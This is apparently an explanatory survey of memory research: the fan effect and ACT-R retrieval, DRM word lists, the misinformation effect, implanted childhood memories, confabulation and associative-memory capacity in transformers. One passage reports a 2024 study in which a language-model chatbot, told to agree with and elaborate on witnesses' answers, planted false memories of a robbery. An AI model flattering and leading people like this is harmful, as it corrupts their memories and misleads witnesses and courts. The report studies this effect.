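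If someone has encountered a fact n times, all about equally long ago, the sum is n times as large as it would be for a single encounter. Because T depends on e^(−B), retrieval then takes 1/n as long. Encountering a fact three times as often would cancel out the effect of raising both fans from 1 to 3. In practice the encounters are spread out, so older ones count for less. Anderson (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, points out that experiments on practice also always involve some forgetting, since they usually last many days.

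This explains why someone can be slow to recall which county a village is in even when they know nothing else about the village. The village has a fan of 1, but B is low for that fact. A famous politician has a very large fan, but people have met the main facts about the politician hundreds of times, so B is high for those facts.

The slowdown also depends on how often people have met the competing facts. Anderson had people study two facts about a lawyer equally often and four facts about a farmer. They studied one of the farmer facts three times as often as each of the others, so it received half of the practice on the farmer, just as each lawyer fact received half of the practice on the lawyer. People recognised that fact about as quickly as the lawyer facts, although it had three competitors instead of one.

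The equation can cover this result if S − ln fan is replaced with S + ln p, where p is a fact's share of all the practice on the concept. When people practise every fact equally, p is 1/fan and the two expressions agree. But if one fact gets half the practice, its p is ½ however many other facts there are. The total strength of the competing facts slows retrieval, and the number of facts is a good measure of that strength only when people have practised them equally.

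### Do people search for facts or for situations?

In a 1991 study by Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks, people learned sentences such as "The potted plant is in the hotel". They were slower to recognize a sentence when the plant was in several places, but showed no fan effect when several objects were in the hotel. The standard network model, if it weights the object and the location equally, predicts that both should slow people down.

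Radvansky and Zacks proposed that people combine such facts into mental models, each representing a situation, rather than storing them separately. A hotel can contain a plant, a pay phone and a welcome mat at the same time, so all three facts fit into one model and are easy to find once a person retrieves it. A plant can't be in three buildings at once, so three locations require three models, which compete during retrieval.

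The theory also implies that the asymmetry should reverse when a place can hold only one person. Radvansky, Spieler and Zacks tested this in 1993 with small places such as telephone booths. Because one person can use several booths in turn but a booth can't hold several people at once, it makes more sense to build the models around people. As the theory predicted, the number of places linked to a person mattered less than the number of people linked to a place. Psychologists call this kind of asymmetry the differential fan effect.

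Anderson and Lynne Reder replied in 1999 that the network could explain these results if people gave the two cues different weights. If the object has a weight of 0.8 and the location 0.2, raising the object's fan from 1 to 3 multiplies retrieval time by 3^0.8, or about 2.4. Raising the location's fan by the same amount multiplies it by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, an increase that would be hard to detect in a response that takes more than a second.

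Their explanation fits the results, but weights estimated from the response times can fit an asymmetry in either direction, whereas the mental-model theory predicts the direction from what the sentences describe. Radvansky (1999), in *The Fan Effect*, argued that the weights explain a broader range of data less well, and that how people organise information into situations affects how they retrieve it.

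Anderson's group later tried to settle this by controlling what people attended to. One group learned facts about people in places from photographs of the people, and answered questions only about where each person was. Each extra fact about a person slowed them by 98 milliseconds, compared with 63 for each extra fact about a place. Another group learned similar facts from a map-like grid, and answered questions only about who was in each place. Each extra fact about a place slowed them by 118 milliseconds, compared with 73 for each extra fact about a person. If people search whole situations, organising the facts around people should have made the person's fan matter less than the place's in the first group.

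This is good evidence that attention changes the size of the fan effect, and that Anderson and Reder's weights are more than a convenient adjustment. It is weaker evidence against mental models, because the instructions may not have produced the single model that the theory requires. A lawyer who visits an airport, a stadium and a classroom is in three scenes, whatever an experimenter tells people to focus on. The telephone booth findings remain the best argument for mental models, since the weights don't explain why the size of a place should change where people direct their attention.

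### Why experts are not slowed to a halt

People can recall a fact faster when they know more about its subject. The fan effect, taken literally, implies the opposite, which would make experts the slowest to answer. Anderson found that people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds to confirm the same of Birch Bayh, a less famous senator at the time, although they surely knew more about Kennedy. The comparison lacked controls, but better-controlled experiments gave the same result.

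Practice is part of the explanation. In an experiment that Peter Pirolli and Anderson published in 1985, people learned sentences such as "The doctor hates the lawyer". Eight sentences used words that appeared in no other sentence, and another eight used words that each appeared in one other sentence. People then took recognition tests five days a week for five weeks, and by the end they had seen every sentence 600 times.

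In both conditions, recognition time followed the curve

T = 0.36 + a(P − 0.5)^(−b)

where T is in seconds, P is the number of days of practice, and a and b are constants. The exponent b was the same with and without the extra fan, as was the minimum time of 0.36 seconds, so practice reduced the fan effect by the same proportion as the rest of the time above that minimum. If a month's practice cuts one second of that time to a quarter of a second, it cuts a delay of 200 milliseconds to 50. The delay gets ever smaller without ever quite reaching zero.

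The ACT-R equations have the same property. Raising B shortens all retrieval times by the same proportion, so the gap between high-fan and low-fan facts shrinks too. Anderson's interpretation in 1983 was slightly different. He thought practice increased the activation a familiar concept could spread, so that it could support quick retrieval of more facts.

Experts also know facts that fit together. Smith, Adams and Schorr (1978) had people learn that Marty had produced a sour note and realised his seam was split. Some people also learned that he had painted an old barn, and this third fact slowed them down. Others learned instead that he had played damaged bagpipes, which connects the sour note and the split seam. This second group was no slower than people who had learned only two facts.

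Connecting facts does not necessarily remove the competition between them. Reder and Anderson suspected that people were answering an easier question, whether the sentence fitted what they knew about Marty. They had people learn several facts about a doctor's train journey, then varied the unstudied sentences in the test. Some people had to reject sentences on unrelated subjects, such as the doctor putting soap in a washer. They could do this by asking whether the sentence fitted the journey, and they showed no fan effect. Others had to reject sentences that did fit the journey, such as the doctor getting on the train, which they had learned about somebody else. These people took much longer and showed a large fan effect.

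Connecting the facts therefore gave people a way around the interference without removing it. Reder and Ross confirmed this by telling people to judge whether each sentence was consistent with what they had studied. The more related facts people knew, the faster they answered. Anderson later found an explanation in a computer simulation of the network, where related facts provide extra paths for activation to converge on their common theme.

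People can often answer everyday questions by judging what fits with what they already know. Someone asked whether Darth Vader is good or evil, for example, need not recall a sentence that says so. But a person who accepts whatever fits will also accept things they never learned. Accepting such sentences was correct in the experiment by Reder and Ross, but it could be a serious mistake for a witness or a historian.

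Organising facts by theme also helps when people need an exact memory. Reder and Anderson taught some people a second set of facts about the doctor, about a running hobby. People were slower when they had learned two themes, but the number of running facts did not affect how quickly they judged a fact about the train journey. Activation seems to reach a theme first and then the facts within it. If so, when someone knows twelve facts in three themes of four, a fact's theme competes with two others, and the fact itself competes with the three others in its theme rather than with all eleven.

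### What happens when the fan is very large?

Experiments on people rarely use fans above 4, although most adults know far more than four things about their mother or their job. In *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, Fisher, Fegley and colleagues used the model to simulate much larger fans. They added an activation threshold. When a fact's activation falls below it, retrieval fails and the simulated person guesses yes or no with equal probability.

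With the tutorial's settings and no random noise, accuracy drops unrealistically sharply, from 100% to 50% at a fan of 4, because activation falls below the threshold once the fan exceeds e^1.6 − 1, or about 3.95. Adding noise makes the decline gradual. Response times still rise with fan, but stay between about 0.9 and 1.6 seconds because failed searches end after a limited time. If this account is right, a very large fan should mostly cause errors and only modest delays.

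As the fan grows, the model's accuracy on studied pairs can fall well below 50% before returning to that level. The more facts it has stored about the hippie, the more likely it is that one other than the tested fact has the highest activation at that moment. If the tested pair is "hippie" and "park", the model may retrieve "hippie" with "church", find a mismatch, and answer no. With some settings it gets almost every studied pair wrong. At still larger fans, all the facts fall below the threshold and the model guesses.

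People probably don't behave like this with facts they know well. The simulation gives every fact the same base strength and leaves out themes, mental models and judgements of plausibility, which seem to protect experts. It is best read as showing that the simple equation for small fans can't fully explain large ones.

Testing these predictions on people would be slow. Fisher and colleagues calculate that an experiment in which every person and place has a fan of f needs at least 2f² pairs, or 1,250 for a fan of 25. At two seconds a pair, going through the list between one and three times would take from 0.7 to 2.1 hours. A fan of 100 would need 20,000 pairs and between 11 and 33 hours, and people would forget many of them along the way. (Researchers can put far longer lists into a language model's prompt, which makes large fans easier to test there.)

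### Does a larger fan also cause errors?

In Anderson's first experiment, people made few errors, and he attributed most of them to the pressure to respond quickly. People often corrected themselves right after pressing the wrong key. But they had learned every fact perfectly beforehand, which left little room for the fan to affect accuracy.

Other experiments do find that accuracy suffers. *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition* describes it as well known that a higher fan leads to more mistakes and longer response times. When Anderson's group had participants focus on the person in each pair, participants correctly recognised 96% of studied pairs if both fans were 1, but only 79% if both were 3. They also took about 400 milliseconds longer on the high-fan pairs, so hurrying does not explain the extra errors.

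Even so, people choose when to stop searching, and some may have given up on a fact they could have retrieved a second later. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling when people answer. In the response-signal procedure, which Schneider and Anderson (2012) used to study the fan effect, people see an item and must answer as soon as a signal appears, after a delay that varies from trial to trial. If a larger fan only slowed retrieval, accuracy for high-fan pairs would match accuracy for low-fan pairs at the longest delays, but a gap would remain if it also made some facts impossible to retrieve. ACT-R allows for either outcome, depending on whether the extra competition lowers a fact's activation below the retrieval threshold.

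The errors seem to come from confusion about which things go together. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* cites an experiment by Buchler and colleagues in which people studied pairs of words. When words appeared in many pairs, people had more trouble retrieving the associations between them, but no more trouble retrieving the words themselves.

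## How do people come to remember things that did not happen?

In the experiments on interference and the fan effect, people mostly confused things they had studied. But people also report remembering words nobody read to them, road signs that were not there, and childhood mishaps that their parents say never happened. Psychologists use different procedures to produce these errors and tend to call them all false memories, though it is far from clear that they have the same cause.

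### Words that were not on the list

In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived a procedure that James Deese had used in the 1950s. They read students lists of words that were all related to one missing word, such as "bed, rest, awake" for "sleep". Psychologists call these DRM lists, after the three researchers, and call the missing word the critical lure.

When the students wrote down the words they could recall, they included the lure for 40% of the lists in the first experiment and 55% in the second, which used longer lists. False recognition was higher. In the second experiment, the students said they had heard 81% of the lures from lists they had already tried to recall and 72% of the lures from lists they had not. They correctly recognized 79% and 65% of the words that had been on those lists. Many insisted that they remembered hearing the lure, and did not just have a feeling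 that it had been there.

Trying to recall a list can affect a later recognition test, so Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025) gave 530 students only recognition tests, using 55 standard lists (*How gist and association affect false memory*). The students recognised 66% of the list words and falsely recognised 60% of the lures. In older data on the same lists, where a recall test had come first, the figures were 80% and 59%. On average, then, the earlier recall test had made the list words easier to recognise but barely changed false recognition of the lures.

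### Spreading activation or a remembered theme?

One explanation, the activation/monitoring framework, borrows the spreading activation that Anderson used to explain the fan effect. Hearing "bed" activates "sleep" a little, as does hearing "rest" or "awake". In the fan effect, a concept divides its activation among many facts, but in a DRM list, many words activate the same word, and their effects add up. At the test, "sleep" comes easily to mind, and people have to decide whether they heard it or only thought of it. A false memory occurs when this check, which psychologists call monitoring, fails.

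*Fuzzy-trace theory* instead holds that people store two records of a list. A verbatim trace preserves the words and how they sounded, while a gist trace preserves what they had in common. Retrieving the verbatim trace of "bed" helps a person reject "sleep", because they have no such detailed memory of "sleep". If they retrieve only the gist (words about sleeping), "sleep" seems at least as likely to have been on the list as the words that were. Verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces, so people should rely more on gist as time passes.

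Evidence supports both theories. People make DRM errors even while doing something else, which suggests that activation spreads automatically. They make fewer when warned about the lures, which suggests that they can check more carefully if they try. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* reviews both findings. *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory* found that people recalled more list words and more lures after sleep, but fewer other wrong words. This fits the idea that sleep preserves a list's theme as well as its words, although stronger associations might have the same effect.

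The theories are hard to separate because words that call each other to mind usually also have related meanings. Chang and colleagues tried to separate them by measuring association and gist individually. They measured association as the probability that people given a list word would name the lure as the first word that came to mind. For gist, they had people rate from 1 to 7 how closely the words in a list were related in meaning. Gist was the best predictor of false recognition, and association was the best predictor of false recall straight after the list. Association mattered less as gist grew stronger.

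Neither theory seems to account for all the data. The results above suggest that association brings the lure to mind and gist makes it seem familiar. But Chang and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with four-word lists, designed to vary gist and association independently, in which only gist affected false recall on a standard test. Either the shorter lists generate too little activation to matter, or the correlation across the longer lists reflects some other property of those lists.

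On either theory, the errors are by-products of something useful. Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, imagine a woman who leaves her shopping list at work. She wrongly recalls sugar being on it, but she also remembers her partner wanted ingredients for a cake, so she comes home with most of the right things. Hinton and colleagues made much the same point about generalisation in their network.

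### The stop sign and the yield sign

The critical lure comes from the person's own mind, but in experiments on the misinformation effect somebody else supplies the false detail. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 colour slides of a red Datsun that turned a corner and knocked down a pedestrian. Half of the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign and half saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign". For about half of the students, the sign in this question was not the one they had seen.

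After reading an unrelated story for 20 minutes, the students saw pairs of slides and chose the one they had seen before. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, but those whose question had named the wrong sign did worse than guessing, at 41%.

The gap of 34 percentage points overstates the harm, because a question that names the right sign reminds people of it. In their next experiment, Loftus and colleagues added a group whose question was neutral and mentioned no sign. With 30 students in each group, 70% chose correctly after a helpful question, 63% after a neutral one and 43% after a misleading one. Compared with the neutral question, the misleading one lowered accuracy by about 20 points, although the groups were small.

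In a third experiment, with 648 students, the misleading question reduced accuracy more when it came just before the test than straight after the slides. Students who received no information about the sign were doing no better than guessing within two days, so by then little memory of it remained to compete with a late suggestion.

### Is the original memory still there?

Loftus and colleagues thought that the false detail either altered the original memory or created a stronger one that suppressed it, which would be a form of retroactive interference. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the results could be explained without any damage to memory. In their experiments, people saw slides of a theft in which a workman held, say, a hammer, then read an account that called it a screwdriver.

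Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer and the rest never noticed it or have forgotten it. Without misinformation, the 60% who don't remember guess between hammer and screwdriver, and half of them guess right, so 70% of all answers are correct. With misinformation, those same people may remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. If all of them do, only 40% of answers are correct. Accuracy falls by 30 points even though the misinformation hasn't erased anyone's memory. It would fall further if some people remembered the hammer but trusted the written account more than their own memory.

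McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test so that people chose between the hammer and a new item, such as a wrench. People who still remember the hammer can pick it, and the rest have to guess, whatever they have read. If misinformation damages the original memory, misled people should still do worse than the control group. Over six experiments, misled people got 72% right and the control group got 75%, a difference small enough to be chance. On the usual test, misled people got 37% right and the control group got 72%.

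Loftus and Schooler (1985), in *Fate of memory*, accepted that people might choose the suggested item for several reasons, but replied that the modified test might be too insensitive to detect real damage to memory. Even if misinformation erased the memory in one person in ten, half of those people would still guess correctly, so accuracy would drop by only five points. In 1994, David Payne and colleagues pooled dozens of experiments that used the modified test and found a small but reliable loss of accuracy.

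Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. When researchers timed people on the modified test, misled people chose as accurately as the control group but took longer, whether their choice was right or wrong. The suggested item was not on the screen, so the delay presumably came from competition in memory, as in the fan effect.

### Do people believe their wrong answers?

A student who remembers the stop sign might still choose the yield sign because the experimenter seemed to want it. To test this, Loftus and colleagues told people the purpose of the study after the test and asked which sign they had seen and which sign the question had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong sign, only two (12%) could now give both correctly. Most of them were therefore probably not complying deliberately, but 17 people are too few to be conclusive, and people may not like to admit that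 they went along with a suggestion.

Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, addressed both disputes by adapting the 1978 experiment for online use, with a car accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled people again chose the correct sign less often. In a second experiment, people chose from four options and bet points on their answers according to their confidence, which gave them a reason to report what they actually remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so compliance explains only part of it.

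Wiechert and colleagues then reversed the order, so that people saw the misleading version before the original. If both versions survive in memory and people recall the more active one, misinformation might be expected to do harm in either position. If misinformation works by overwriting or blocking an existing memory, it can do harm only when it comes second. The effect vanished when the order was reversed, which favours overwriting or blocking. They are cautious about this conclusion because changing the order may have changed other things. The original version, now seen last, would also have been fresher in memory, and that alone could have given it an advantage.

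People may come to remember things that did not happen for more than one reason. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* is a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants. On average, misinformation reduced accuracy by 0.735 of a standard deviation, a substantial effect, but the results varied enormously between studies. The effect was larger where the control group remembered the event better. The meta-analysis concludes that memory and strategy both contribute, and that the misinformation effect may be "a constellation of related phenomena".

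### Judging where a memory came from

A witness who remembers both the hammer in the slides and the screwdriver in the text can still mistake where the screwdriver came from. Marcia Johnson and her colleagues argued that memories carry no label recording their source. People infer the source when they remember, from qualities such as how vivid the image is, whether it has a place and time, and whether it includes traces of their own thinking. This inference is called source monitoring, and it includes the checking that goes wrong in the DRM procedure. If a detail in a written report prompted a clear mental picture, a person may later mistake it for something they saw.

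If people endorse misinformation because they have misjudged its source, making them think about sources should help. People do usually accept fewer false details when they have to say on the test whether each one came from the event, the later account or both.

Repeating a false detail makes people more likely to accept it, but hearing it from several people may add nothing. The two usually occur together, because each extra witness who gives a false detail also repeats it. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) separated them in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility*. In the first experiment, 267 students watched an excerpt from a television drama about a bank robbery and read three interviews. A false detail appeared either once or three times, and the interviews came from either one witness or three.

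Repetition made people more suggestible, whether the suggestions came from one witness or several. O'Donnell and colleagues thought people might have overlooked the code numbers that identified the witnesses in the written version, so they ran the experiment again with filmed interviews and different actresses. The number of witnesses still had no effect. The researchers conclude that people rely on how easily a detail comes to mind rather than on who told them about it. An earlier experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza complicates this conclusion, because people made more errors when they received the same suggestion in print, audio and video than when they received it three times in one form.

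Warnings also work, even after people have met the misinformation, but the evidence comes mostly from events that people saw only once. Witnesses often have to report repeated events, and they can mistake details of one occasion for details of another. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, analysed data from 298 people who had watched four videos of undercover surveillance missions with the same basic plot but different details. A supposed fellow agent then described the first mission, making some errors that were entirely new and others that were details from one of the other three missions. Before the tests, half of the participants read a warning that said other people's reports can contain mistakes and told them to rely on their own memory of the first mission.

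The warning had no detectable effect when people recalled the mission in their own words or answered open questions. On the multiple-choice test, it reduced acceptance of entirely new false details from about 25% to 16%, but acceptance of details borrowed from other missions barely changed, from 17% to 16%. Source monitoring explains the contrast well. Someone who tries to picture a detail that appeared only in the agent's account will probably find no image of it, but they will have an image of a detail from the third mission, even though it comes from the wrong day.

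Smołka and Rubínová report that misinformation reduced the number of correct answers, but mainly because the comparison included details that the agent had repeated accurately. On the multiple-choice test, people who had not been warned averaged 1.17 correct answers out of 2 about details she had mentioned only vaguely, and 1.16 or 1.12 about details she had got wrong. When people already had many similar events to remember, false details seem to have replaced other wrong answers more than right ones.

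A chatbot can supply misinformation as well. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, had 200 people watch a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, such as one about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. People later gave false answers on 36.4% of the misleading points if a chatbot running on a language model had questioned them, 26.8% if the chatbot had followed a fixed script, 21.6% if they had filled in a survey, and 10.8% if they had not been questioned. A week later the figures were 36.8%, 28.4%, 29.2% and 20.4%, so the gap between the first and last groups had narrowed from about 26 points to 16. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and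 elaborate on them, so the experiment shows the effect of a flattering interviewer. McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection also applies here, because people may have believed what an "AI police chatbot" told them without coming to remember it.

### Lost in a shopping mall

People can falsely remember whole events as well as details. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people descriptions of four events from their childhood, based on information from an older relative. Three were true, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. After a written survey and two interviews, six of the 24 reported remembering the invented event in whole or in part. Lawyers and expert witnesses have cited the study ever since in cases about recovered memories of abuse, although Loftus and Pickrell presented it only as proof that false memories of whole events were possible.

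Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people. The researchers built each story from details a relative supplied, including the name of a shop, who usually went along and what the child liked there. In one story, a five-year-old runs ahead to the sweets aisle of a supermarket in Charleville, loses sight of her mother, and cries until an elderly lady helps. Interviewers asked about each event on two occasions and encouraged participants with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". By the researchers' coding, 35% of participants formed a false memory. The Skeptic's *Replicating a classic false memory study* divides this into 8% with full memories and 27% with partial ones.

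These rates are typical. Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied one coding scheme to 423 people from eight such studies and found that, on average, 30.4% remembered the false event. Another 23% accepted to some degree that it had happened but didn't remember it. The share who remembered it rose to 46.1% in studies where the suggestion contained personal details, the researchers had people imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. Imagining probably helps because it uses some of the same brain systems as remembering, so a person who has pictured a crying child in a sweets aisle can later recall that picture.

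All of these percentages depend on what counts as a memory. In *Lost in the Mall*, Andrews and Brewin rechecked the Irish transcripts for six details that the false story had suggested. People whom the original researchers had credited with a false memory explicitly recalled fewer than two of the details on average. Among them, 20% of those with a "full" memory and 58% of those with a "partial" one did not recall being lost. If The Skeptic's breakdown is right, that is about half of all the false memories in the study. SciTechDaily reports that 30% of these people recalled none of the details with any confidence.

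Some of the memories may also have been real. Murphy and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a third of those who started, because a relative thought they might once have got lost in this way. Since the experience is so common, some relatives of the remaining 123 had probably forgotten such an event or never heard about it. Andrews and Brewin thought half of the reports could have been about real events, and put the true rate of false memories at 4%, or about five people.

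A reply, *Still Lost in the Mall*, rejects that figure. It argues mainly that memory is reconstructive, so it is unreasonable to expect a false memory to reproduce a researcher's script. That seems right, since people also forget most of the details of real events. But even if memory is reconstructive, a person who does not recall being lost can hardly be said to have a false memory of it.

The two sides also interpret the participants' own judgments differently. Murphy and colleagues report that many participants said they remembered the invented event or believed it had happened, and that mock jurors tended to find the participants' accounts convincing. Andrews and Brewin point out that the researchers still found many more false memories than the participants did. Counting belief and memory separately would help, as Wade et al. argue. They recoded a study by Shaw and Porter in which 70%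 of people had supposedly formed false memories of committing a crime, and found that fewer than half of that 70% seemed to remember the crime rather than merely believe they had committed it.

Despite the dispute, it still holds that suggestion can make a fair number of people believe in an event that did not happen, and that some of them, perhaps far fewer than a third, come to remember it. Courts therefore have reason to worry, but they can't tell from these findings how likely any particular memory is to be false.

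### Is there such a thing as a false-memory-prone person?

If all these errors came from one weakness, people prone to one kind should be prone to the others. Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) tested this with 120 students in *False Memory ≠ False Memory*. The students watched security footage of a jewellery robbery, then received false details about it, either in a written statement or from an actor posing as another witness. They also studied five DRM lists. They falsely recognised 68% of the critical lures, compared with 3% of unrelated new words, and accepted misinformation about the robbery.

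Ost and colleagues found no relationship between the two kinds of error. They calculated 30 correlations between measures of one and measures of the other. The average was −.01, and even the strongest, −.10, could easily have arisen by chance.

A correlation can look weak because the measures are unreliable. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. In this experiment, reliability averaged about .54 for the DRM measures and .57 for misinformation, so even a perfect correlation would have appeared as about .55. A true correlation of .5 would have appeared as about .28, which a study of 120 people would probably have detected. A true correlation of .2 would have appeared as .11 and probably been missed. A strong link between DRM errors and misinformation errors is therefore very unlikely, but a weak one is still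 possible.

Other evidence is mixed. Puddifoot and Bortolotti cite research in which people who falsely recalled more DRM lures were also less accurate, months later, about where they had been when they heard important news. Some studies, but not all, have found more DRM errors among people who report past lives or abduction by aliens. Several laboratory studies of false memories about people's own lives have found no connection with DRM errors.

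Ost and colleagues' result counts most heavily against the idea that both errors come from a general weakness in source monitoring. Misinformation may work partly through trust in another person's account, whereas nobody suggests the lure in a DRM list. The two errors could still share a mechanism if people all check their memories in roughly the same way and differ mainly in other respects, such as how much they trust a witness. But "false memory" describes only an outcome, so we can't assume that a result from word lists also holds for eyewitness or childhood memories. Similarly, a language model's failure on a DRM test doesn't show that it will make other kinds of false-memory error.

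### Patients who confabulate

Healthy people rarely act on a false memory for long, but some patients with brain damage do. Armin Schnider, a Swiss neurologist, described a 58-year-old woman who was in hospital after a blood vessel burst in her brain. She insisted that she had to go home and feed her baby, who was by then over 30.

In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished this kind of confabulation, which he called spontaneous, from the provoked kind. A provoked confabulation is a wrong answer to a question or a memory test. Kopelman found that when patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease retold a short story, they made errors similar to those healthy people made after a week's delay. He therefore considered provoked confabulation a normal response to a weak memory. Spontaneous confabulation occurs without prompting and can be persistent and elaborate.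 Kopelman thought it usually involved frontal lobe damage as well as memory loss.

Most explanations of spontaneous confabulation attribute it to a failure to check retrieved memories. Morris Moscovitch divides retrieval into two stages. First, a cue quickly and effortlessly brings to mind whatever is most closely associated with it. The frontal lobes then check whether the result makes sense and answers the question. A patient who has lost the second stage accepts whatever the first produces. This implies that patients should also confabulate about matters outside their own lives, and Moscovitch and Melo (1997) found that they did when asked about historical events.

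Schnider thinks the failure is more specific. He showed patients a series of pictures and asked them to point out any that appeared for the second time. Later he showed the same pictures again and asked them to point out only those repeated within the new series. Patients who confabulated spontaneously were much more likely than other patients with poor memories to pick out pictures they had previously seen only in the earlier series. They recognised the pictures correctly but could not tell that the memory did not belong to the present. The result looks like an extreme form of proactive interference. On this account, the woman in hospital had a true memory of feeding her baby and could not set it aside as out of date.

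Schnider's theory is a better fit for patients who act on old habits and duties than for those who tell fantastic stories with no basis in their past. Moscovitch's theory covers more cases, but because it allows checking to fail in many ways, it predicts less about which errors a given patient will make.

Poor memory can make some kinds of false memory less common. In 1996 Daniel Schacter and colleagues gave DRM lists to patients with amnesia, who correctly recognised fewer list words and falsely recognised fewer lures than healthy people did. A person has to remember enough of a list to know its theme before the theme can mislead them.

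## How does a network that stores facts on top of one another confuse them?

Psychologists infer how human memories compete from people's errors and delays, but in a simple artificial memory the competition can be calculated directly. The usual model is an associative memory, which returns a value when given a key. Here the key is a vector representing a question, such as where Marie Curie was born, and the value is a vector representing the answer, Warsaw. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can recall facts using associative memories. It is less certain that large models do this, but if they do, the same calculation predicts where they should make errors.

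### The simplest store

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix, W. To store one fact with key v and answer u, multiply them to form the matrix uvᵀ, in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in u times the b-th number in v. To store N facts, add their matrices together:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_N v_Nᵀ

Every entry of W now holds a little of every fact. Multiplying W by the key of fact i gives

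Wvᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ·vᵢ) + Σ uₖ(vₖ·vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other facts, and the dot stands for the inner product, which measures how much two vectors overlap. If every vector has length 1, then vᵢ·vᵢ is 1 and the first term is exactly the right answer. The sum is crosstalk, the part of the readout that comes from facts other than the one asked for. Each possible answer then gets a score, which is its inner product with the readout, and the answer with the highest score wins.

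Keys at right angles to one another would produce no crosstalk, but a space of d dimensions can hold only d such directions. If a store holds more than d facts, their keys must overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

Suppose the keys and answers are vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in d = 1,000 dimensions. The inner product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d, or 0.03, in size and can be positive or negative. Each stored fact changes a wrong answer's score by the product of two inner products, one between keys and one between answers, which is about 1/d, or 0.001. These changes have random signs and largely cancel, so N facts together change the score by about √N/d.

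With 10,000 facts, the crosstalk on a typical wrong answer is about 0.1, against a signal of 1 for the right answer. The right answer has to score higher than all of the nearly 10,000 wrong ones. The highest of that many random scores is usually about 3.9 times the typical size, or roughly 0.4, so the right answer still comes first by a wide margin. With 100,000 facts, typical crosstalk rises to 0.32 and the highest wrong score to about 1.4. The right answer's own score also varies by about 0.32 either side of 1, so it comes first only about 12% of the time.

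The overloaded store still holds the facts, however. For a typical question, only about 80 of the 100,000 answers outscore the right one. In a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, the right one would score higher about 99% of the time. This resembles Heine's finding that interference harmed people's recall of syllables but not their recognition of them. In the store, recall is harder than recognition because the right answer must outscore every other answer at once.

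### How many facts fit

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves how many facts a matrix can store when the keys and answers are random. For N facts in d dimensions, the largest wrong score is about √(2N ln N)/d, which reaches the signal of 1 when d² = 2N ln N. A matrix that returns every right answer exists above that number of dimensions, but not below it. In 1,000 dimensions, the formula puts the limit at about 46,500 facts.

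To prove the limit, they require a certain sum involving the entries of W to be positive for each pairing of a right answer with a wrong one. They then find positive weights for which the weighted sums add up to zero, whatever W is. If a matrix met every condition, that total would have to be positive, so no such matrix exists.

Adding up the pairs does not reach this limit. It is certain to recall every fact only when d² exceeds 8N ln N, which allows at most about 13,200 facts in 1,000 dimensions. Between the two limits, the sum recalls most facts correctly but fails on a few with bad crosstalk. Barnfield and colleagues fix this by reserving a small block of dimensions to boost only the facts whose correct answer scores below, or barely above, a wrong one.

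Training finds a similar solution without instructions. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same limit by a different route and also trained matrices to see how they stored facts. In a plain sum, the scores of right answers are widely spread, so some are much higher than they need to be while others are too low. In a trained matrix close to its limit, the right scores cluster just above the largest wrong score. This is efficient, but it leaves each fact little margin if anything else changes. (The limits are exact only for very large matrices. At the sizes Giorlandino and colleagues tested, trained matrices stored somewhat more than the formula predicts.)

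A matrix can hold a few more facts if the right answer only has to rank highly. By Barnfield and colleagues' formula for this looser goal, a matrix in 1,000 dimensions can hold about 123,000 facts and still rank nearly every right answer in the top 1%. This might be useful in a language model, where later layers could select from the top candidates.

In networks with more parts, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues proved this for a plain matrix, a two-layer feed-forward network, and a transformer with one layer of attention, up to factors that grow slowly with the number of facts. The transformer can store facts in either its attention or its feed-forward weights. The researchers also trained transformers of many shapes on invented facts, and the largest number a model could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to its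 size. No design could do much better, because recording N facts with M possible answers takes at least N log₂ M bits. For 46,500 facts in a matrix of a million numbers, that minimum is about 720,000 bits.

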